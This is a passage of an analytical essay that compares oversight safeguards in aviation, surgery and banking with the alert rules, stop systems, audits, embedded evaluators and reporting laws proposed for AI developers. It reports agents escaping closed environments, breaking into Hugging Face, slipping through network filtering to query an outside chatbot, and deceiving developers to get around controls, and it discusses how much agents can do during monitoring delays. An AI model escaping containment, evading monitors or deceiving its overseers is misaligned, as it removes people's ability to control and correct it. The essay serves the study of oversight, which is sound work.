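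The NTSB sometimes blames the regulator. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight because four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* attributes the accident to Boeing's poor training and supervision, and adds that the FAA contributed because its inspections missed repeated problems with the same procedure.

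The NTSB can only recommend changes, but it publishes its evidence, and the Secretary of Transportation has to reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department. The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives a figure between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008. These figures are so steady that they are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 per cent. In aviation it closed 17 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, a rate of 68 per cent.

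The overall rate is high for a body that cannot compel anyone, but the measure favors the NTSB. It leaves out recommendations that are still open, including any that a recipient has resisted for years. The NTSB itself decides whether a response is good enough, and it counts acceptable alternatives as successes. Its staff may also avoid recommending changes they know nobody will make. Most importantly, the rate measures how often recipients follow the advice, not how many lives this saves or how much of the success comes from the NTSB's independence.

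The NTSB's full investigations are slow; the Alaska Airlines report took 17 months. But the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before an investigation ends. It did so less than six weeks after the Washington collision, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

### Checklists, and whether people use them

A patient can die in surgery because someone on the team knew about an allergy or a missing instrument and did not mention it. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves and discuss likely problems. This gives a junior nurse who has noticed something wrong a set time to mention it, without having to interrupt a surgeon.

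In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The hospitals were in places as different as Seattle, London, New Delhi and a small town in Tanzania. David Urbach and colleagues made the same comparison across 101 hospitals in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a smaller study in Norway, a randomised trial in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order. This let the researchers also compare operations with and without it over the same months.

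| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) | Norway (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations before or without the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Operations with it | 3,955 | 106,370 | 2,263 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% | 1.6% fell to 1.0% |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% | 19.9% fell to 11.5% |

The small changes in Ontario and the fall in deaths in Norway could have been due to chance, but the fall in complications in Norway could not.

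The original study had no comparison group, so other improvements during those months may explain part of the result. The teams also knew that researchers were watching them. The death rate fell most in the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. In the richer countries it fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals started with low death rates, so they had less room to improve. Even so, the Ontario study had enough patients to rule out a reduction in deaths of close to half, but not one of up to a fifth.

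The other likely reason for the difference is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the form without changing how teams worked. The province required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation, but staff can tick a box without doing the check. In the 2009 study, researchers helped each hospital introduce the checklist and observed some of what teams did. The proportion of patients who received all six basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 per cent.

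Surgical teams can adopt a safety checklist without fully following it. Sharon Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations at five UK hospitals for *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (2013). Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87 per cent of operations, but shared all the required information in just over half of those pauses. They attempted the final check in only 9 per cent of operations.

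A regulator who counts completed forms can't tell whether a checklist works, and might make hospitals more likely to fill in forms without doing the checks. To find out, someone has to watch a team use the checklist, or at least look for operations that were stopped because of an answer on it.

### Risk officers with standing

Banks have long employed people to warn about dangerous loans and investments, but some banks give them much more influence than others. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured this influence at more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They scored each company on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also included how experienced and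 active the board's risk committee was.

Pay can help measure safety because it indicates whose objections count. A risk officer who earns a tenth as much as the head of trading will probably find it hard to stop a profitable trade.

Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a company's average share-price loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

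Reverse causation can distort this comparison in either direction. A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, and the officer then gets credit for the bank's existing habits. Or a bank may hire a strong risk officer because it is already in trouble, as some companies do with outside directors, which would make good risk management look harmful.

Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this in three ways, and the association remained. They used scores from before the crisis to predict results during it, so the crisis could not have caused the appointments. In the longer data, they compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between companies, such as a traditionally cautious culture. They also used a statistical model that allows past risk to influence how a company later organises its risk management.

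These methods cannot rule out every alternative explanation. A new chief executive might appoint a stronger risk officer and sell the riskiest investments in the same year, and the sales would tend to inflate the study's estimate of the officer's effect. Most of the companies also faced the same crisis, so they provide less evidence than 70 independent cases would. And a share price reflects the danger to shareholders, who may expect the government to rescue the bank.

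Another study suggests that reporting lines matter as well as rank. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. This study has the same weakness, since a board that wants to hear directly from its risk officer probably differs in other ways too.

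### Which safeguards have the strongest evidence

The safeguards below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that they reduced harm, not by how useful they would be to an AI developer.

| Safeguard | Best evidence that it works | Does it depend on frequent, comparable events? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surgical checklist | A randomised trial found fewer complications; results on deaths are mixed | Yes, for testing and refining it |
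| 2. Risk officers with standing | Banks with stronger risk officers did better in one crisis | Largely, because banks measure risk from past prices and losses |
| 3. Independent technical authority | Far fewer submarine losses after 1963, with several other possible causes | No, but it needs settled technical standards |
| 4. Reporting without blame | Many more reports, and some hazards corrected | Partly, because patterns emerge from many reports |
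| 5. Independent investigation | Recipients adopt most recommendations | No, though repeated accidents make the lessons more reliable |

The order of the second and third is debatable. SUBSAFE's record is more dramatic than the bank study's results, and it concerns disasters rather than share prices. But Ellul and Yerramilli could compare companies with stronger and weaker risk officers in the same years, while SUBSAFE had no comparable American submarine fleet operating without it. Reporting and investigation come last mainly because nobody has measured their effect on accidents well, not because there is good evidence that they fail.

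AI developers cannot test safeguards against catastrophe the way surgeons tested the surgical checklist. Surgeons perform similar operations every day, and a hospital soon learns whether the patient survived. AI developers release relatively few models, each differs from the last, and there has been no series of AI catastrophes to count. An AI company's safety staff also have no record of the worst dangers comparable to the decades of loan losses a bank's risk officer can cite when arguing with a trader.

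This problem limits reporting less than it might seem to, because although catastrophes may be rare, smaller failures, such as an agent getting past a barrier, seem common enough for staff to report and compare. A single serious incident can also justify an independent investigation, as long as the investigators can get the records and question the people involved.

A technical authority can be effective even when accidents are rare, because its engineers check the work against a standard before anything goes wrong. The navy knows what pressure a pipe joint has to withstand at a given depth, and it can test the joint. But for many questions about an AI model's behaviour, nobody yet knows what test would be enough, so an independent engineer might not know what evidence to demand. The standard is much clearer for a model's surroundings, such as whether a test environment is closed.

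## Safeguards adopted by or proposed for AI developers

OpenAI's 2026 reforms first addressed whether a model's environment is closed, which engineers already know how to test. The company has since added rules about who responds to an alert, when a job must stop and which checks a model must pass before employees can use it. Researchers have proposed audits and outside investigations, and lawmakers have required developers to report incidents. Nearly all of these measures are less than a year old, so the evidence consists mostly of company announcements and a few incidents.

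### Who responds and who decides

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August 2026, includes a plan for handling models that behave in unintended ways. The plan lists behaviours that staff will have to escalate: attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security. Each level of severity will have its own response. OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

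Those decision rights address the problem of an unclear mandate. The right to approve a restart may be the most useful, because whoever must approve it has a reason to ask what has changed since the shutdown.

The triggers closely match what OpenAI's agents did that summer, so staff would recognise a repeat, but a new kind of misbehaviour might not match any trigger. A responder could also rate an event one level too low and then correctly follow the rules for that level. Adding a trigger for any behaviour that responders cannot explain would catch some of these cases but cause more false alarms. In August OpenAI was still developing the plan, and its report did not name who would hold the decision rights.

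### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

On 18 August OpenAI described a more definite rule. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

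OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before Challenger's launch engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe. But the people on call still judge what counts as a false alert. On 27 June, the activity came from an authorised hacking test, which gave the responders a reassuring explanation, and they could have cleared such an alert in good faith within half an hour.

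A real incident tested the new arrangements on 20 September. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

| Step | OpenAI's aim | 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An alert goes out | Within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up the activity | About 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question |
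| Someone acknowledges it | No published figure | 3 minutes later |
| Staff pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false | Within 30 minutes | About two and a half hours after the alert |

The rule seems meant for events like an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment. If it applied, staff missed the limit by about two hours. The training run should also have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff may have relied on the automatic stop and not noticed at first that it had failed, which would fit Sagan's warning that one safeguard can make people less careful about another. They may just as well have struggled to shut the job down, or spent the time arguing about whether to do it.

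OpenAI's next measure would help with only some of these problems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the system acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay arises because computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too.

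The attack on Hugging Face illustrates how much agents can do during these delays. The agents took about 17,600 automated actions there over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At this average rate, agents would take about three actions in 35 seconds, 150 in half an hour and 730 in two and a half hours. Once Control Room works, almost all the remaining delay is the time people take to decide.

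Stopping everything when Control Room fails is the cautious choice. But if its faults often interrupt healthy jobs, engineers will have good reasons to ask for exemptions, and each exemption may look harmless.

Lawmakers also want a power to halt models. Stan describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill by Senator John Kennedy, which another senator blocked in September, would leave that power with the companies. The Lieu and Moran bill would help if a company refused to act, but it would do little in a case like that of 20 September, because the secretary would have learned of the problem from OpenAI.

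### The two pauses

In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and it added blocks to two independent layers of its network. It abandoned training of the model that had reached the chatbot.

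OpenAI's September pause is better evidence than its August pause that an alert can now lead to a halt. The August pause came after a break-in at another company had already become public. In September, OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem, and OpenAI paused for eleven days and published a report even though the agent had done little apparent harm.

Neither pause shows that an oversight body can force OpenAI to stop. The August announcement does not mention the SSC, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. OpenAI also did not specify how much evidence it needed to resume the largest run, only that it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Without a fixed threshold, people can sincerely come to believe they have enough evidence as the downsides of waiting grow.

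### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, a requirement that resembles a navy hold point.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on closed environments and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training to make a model behave. When staff use a model, it has far more access, including to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier work by Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved.

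The first review comes early enough that developers can easily make the changes reviewers ask for. But the July break-in happened during research, before any model would have reached this review.

The wording also leaves unclear who can refuse to approve a model. In 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "may" check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them. By contrast, a navy reviewer has to sign before a submarine can sail. If nobody at OpenAI has to refer a decision to the SAG, a team can approve its own model in good faith because it sees nothing unusual.

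A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies this idea to research itself. It proposes that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers can't predict as they could an aircraft's.

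Aircraft safety cases have failed too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. A safety case completed shortly before had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He also found that the manufacturer had not told its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved, so the failure was not due to honest complacency alone.

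A team that has spent months on a model will find it easier to collect evidence that the model is safe than evidence that it isn't. One remedy is to pay someone outside the team to write the opposing case, using the same evidence, before anyone approves the team's safety case.

### A specialist on the committee

Someone on the SSC has to be able to recognise a bad safety case. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, has the technical background to do so.

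In his statement, Christiano gave two main reasons for thinking the danger was close. AI may soon automate AI research, and he thinks the following six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, resist human control and hide what they have done. Faster progress would leave less time to solve the second problem. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", including by slowing down where necessary.

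His appointment addresses only the part of the information asymmetry that comes from not understanding the evidence. He can interpret a test result, but someone still has to send it to him. Access may matter more than expertise, as it did for the outside directors that Duchin and colleagues studied.

Other directors might also defer to Christiano on every technical question. The committee would then have only one reviewer in practice, and would miss whatever he missed. His presence may also reassure outsiders even if he is losing arguments in private. Christiano anticipated this last problem when he wrote that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

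### Auditors who can see inside

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by more than 40 researchers, calls for external verification of AI developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would see confidential records and interview staff, then publish a summary. The board would receive the full report, so directors would have an account of the company that its managers had not written.

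The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 auditors have more access and examine the company as a whole, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception.

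Level 2 might already be enough for good-faith failures. An auditor can find a broken reporting line by reading minutes and asking engineers what happened to their last three warnings, which doesn't require catching anyone lying.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came fairly close to a company-wide audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they monitored them. The assessment covered each company as a whole and was not tied to a release date, but each company approved which confidential facts METR could publish. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and some of these agents had escaped from closed environments. The report came out in May 2026, the month OpenAI's agents began using their message board.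 This unusually deep assessment described the general danger before the break-in but did not prevent it.

The proposal also warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and that auditors could depend on fees from the companies they audit. It suggests a body to supervise auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron collapsed. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all do this kind of assessment and could gain from more demand for it. Their recommendations therefore deserve close scrutiny, though these contributors also know better than most people what access an auditor needs.

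### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and habits, which a test of the finished model can't reveal.

On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. The arrangement OpenAI announced in November is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". They are investigating whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether monitoring would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

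Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also judged the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work. The Nightingale researchers, who had uncovered the agents' activity on the German wiki, said Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding.

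OpenAI may have had honest reasons to start small. Six outsiders with an employee's access could leak a model or a trade secret, and the company had little experience supervising such outsiders. Expanding the pilot later would be consistent with the pledge, but ending it without wider access would show that the critics were right.

The complaint suggests that one part of the design is working. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can discount a reassuring result based on too little access. Without that right, a narrow assessment could mislead people even if everything in it were true.

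### Finding root causes

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for companies to log every incident in which agents defy their developers' intentions, and for independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish which models were involved, whether the models tried to deceive anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedy would remove the cause.

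Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In some cases they might retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour under investigation disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a shorter report first. METR and Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not query the main model.

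METR's questions are mostly about models. An investigation could answer them all and still not explain why an alert went to the wrong team or who approved a restart. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB examined Boeing's training and the regulator's inspections as well as the missing bolts. An equally broad investigation of an AI incident would need meeting minutes, messages and interviews with managers. Companies will probably be less willing to provide these than records of what their agents did.

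### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that companies employ internal auditors to check whether their risk management works. Internal auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through a committee. Schuett expected them to find practices that were documented but not followed, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

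He also noted that internal audit slows people down, that managers can capture it, and that it achieves little if the auditors can't recognise bad practices. An auditor trained in accounting could confirm that a safety test took place without noticing that it measured the wrong thing.

No developer appears to have publicly described an internal audit team that checks its frontier safety work and reports directly to the board. Google's parent company and other large listed companies have internal auditors, but they may not examine dangerous capabilities. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories, including OpenAI, should make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about severe risks, with support from internal audit "or equivalent". This is close to Schuett's idea, though "equivalent" leaves companies a lot of choice.

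A team like this could help the SSC considerably because it would be on site all year, know whom to ask, and report to directors. But it would also share the company's culture, so it would be better suited to finding broken procedures than to challenging assumptions that everyone at the company holds.

### Duties to report and protection for whistleblowers

Three sets of rules now require or will require developers to report incidents to public officials.

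| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | In use since August 2025; the European Commission gained powers to enforce the underlying law in August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | From 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for other serious harm; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
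| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline for most purposes | Shorter deadlines for worse harm |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection | General state labour law applies | Signatories promise not to retaliate; EU whistleblower law also applies |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and a person is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or developers lose control of a model and it injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except during tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

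Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI could have argued in good faith that only the fourth definition was relevant and that it did not clearly apply. California mostly requires reports after harm has occurred, whereas aviation's confidential reporting system collects near misses because people can learn from them before anyone dies.

Europe's definition covers cyberattacks, but it is unclear which models it applies to. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the work, since European law mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. The agents also included GPT-5.6 Sol, so a regulator might be able to apply the rules on the basis of that model instead.

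California's whistleblower rules may do more to inform boards than the state's reporting deadlines do. The rules protect employees who work on the risk of critical incidents and reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public or has broken the act. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning can therefore reach the board even if the executives who received it think the matter is closed.

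But a team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet in late May, less than seven weeks before the break-in on 11 July, and that whole period could fall between two quarterly reports. The reports also go to the company's directors, and the law does not require anyone to pass them to the Foundation's committee. The act's list of protected recipients also leaves out outside evaluators, who are at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers, so an engineer could make an honest disclosure to METR and have no protection under this law.

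There is little public information about how these laws worked in 2026. It includes the alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex, the California attorney general's investigation of the break-in, and OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the wiki. California will begin publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether companies had few incidents, or had many that they decided didn't meet the definitions.

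### Which failures the measures address

The table sets each measure against the four mechanisms by which honest oversight fails.

| Measure | Information asymmetry | Unclear mandate | Bad timing | Poor communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers and decision rights | Partly | Mainly | | Mainly |
| 30-minute rule | | Partly | Mainly | |
| Control Room | | | Mainly | |
| Reviews between stages | Partly | Partly | Mainly | |
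| Safety cases | Mainly | | Partly | |
| Specialist director | Mainly | | | |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Mainly | | Partly | |
| Root-cause investigations | Mainly | | | |
| Internal audit | Mainly | Partly | | Partly |
| Incident-reporting laws | Mainly | Partly | Partly | |
| Whistleblower rules | Partly | | | Mainly |

The information column lists the most measures, but several of them depend on records that the company selects, so one omission could weaken them all. Two gaps are more worrying. None of the measures defines "safety and security", which sets the limits of the SSC's power, and none would help a board whose staff and investors refuse to accept its decision, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

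### Speed, paperwork and money

The measures slow developers down. Sabin reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company argue that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to a summary of their post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

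The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, a rival whose time horizon doubled every 3.6 months would have gained roughly 17 per cent. That overstates the loss, because much of OpenAI's work continued. An occasional pause like this would probably not set a company back much, but frequent ones would add up, and some of the lost work would be safety research. Presumably for that reason, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

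Altman and his colleagues want developers to adopt shared rules that would require them to prove their safeguards are adequate before their models pass agreed thresholds. Cautious developers would then be at less of a disadvantage. But the proposal does not specify the thresholds, and a company could use it to justify waiting until its rivals agree.

The worry about paperwork applies to some measures much more than others. Engineers can test every week whether Control Room stops a model, whereas a safety case can be long and polished but still wrong. Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use of a surgical checklist, but it brought little measurable benefit. OpenAI could show that its reviews are more than paperwork by publishing how many models each review held back and what the reviewers asked for. A long run of approvals would be a reason to test the reviewers with a model that has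 a planted fault, though it would not prove that the reviews were ineffective.

Commercial incentives are harder to guard against, because managers adopted most of these measures and can abandon them. The narrowing of Altman's pledge within about two months may be an example. The September pause suggests that safeguards can withstand commercial pressure, since OpenAI accepted a real loss after an incident that outsiders might never have discovered. But the company was then under investigation and public scrutiny, and nobody has seen how it would respond to a similar alert with less scrutiny and a competitor about to launch.

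A law can make it harder for a developer to abandon a safety commitment. Under California's act, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI writes its 30-minute rule into that framework, a manager who ignores an alert to meet a launch date will put the company at risk of a penalty. But the act also gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to keep the current wording, under which teams are only "expected to pause".
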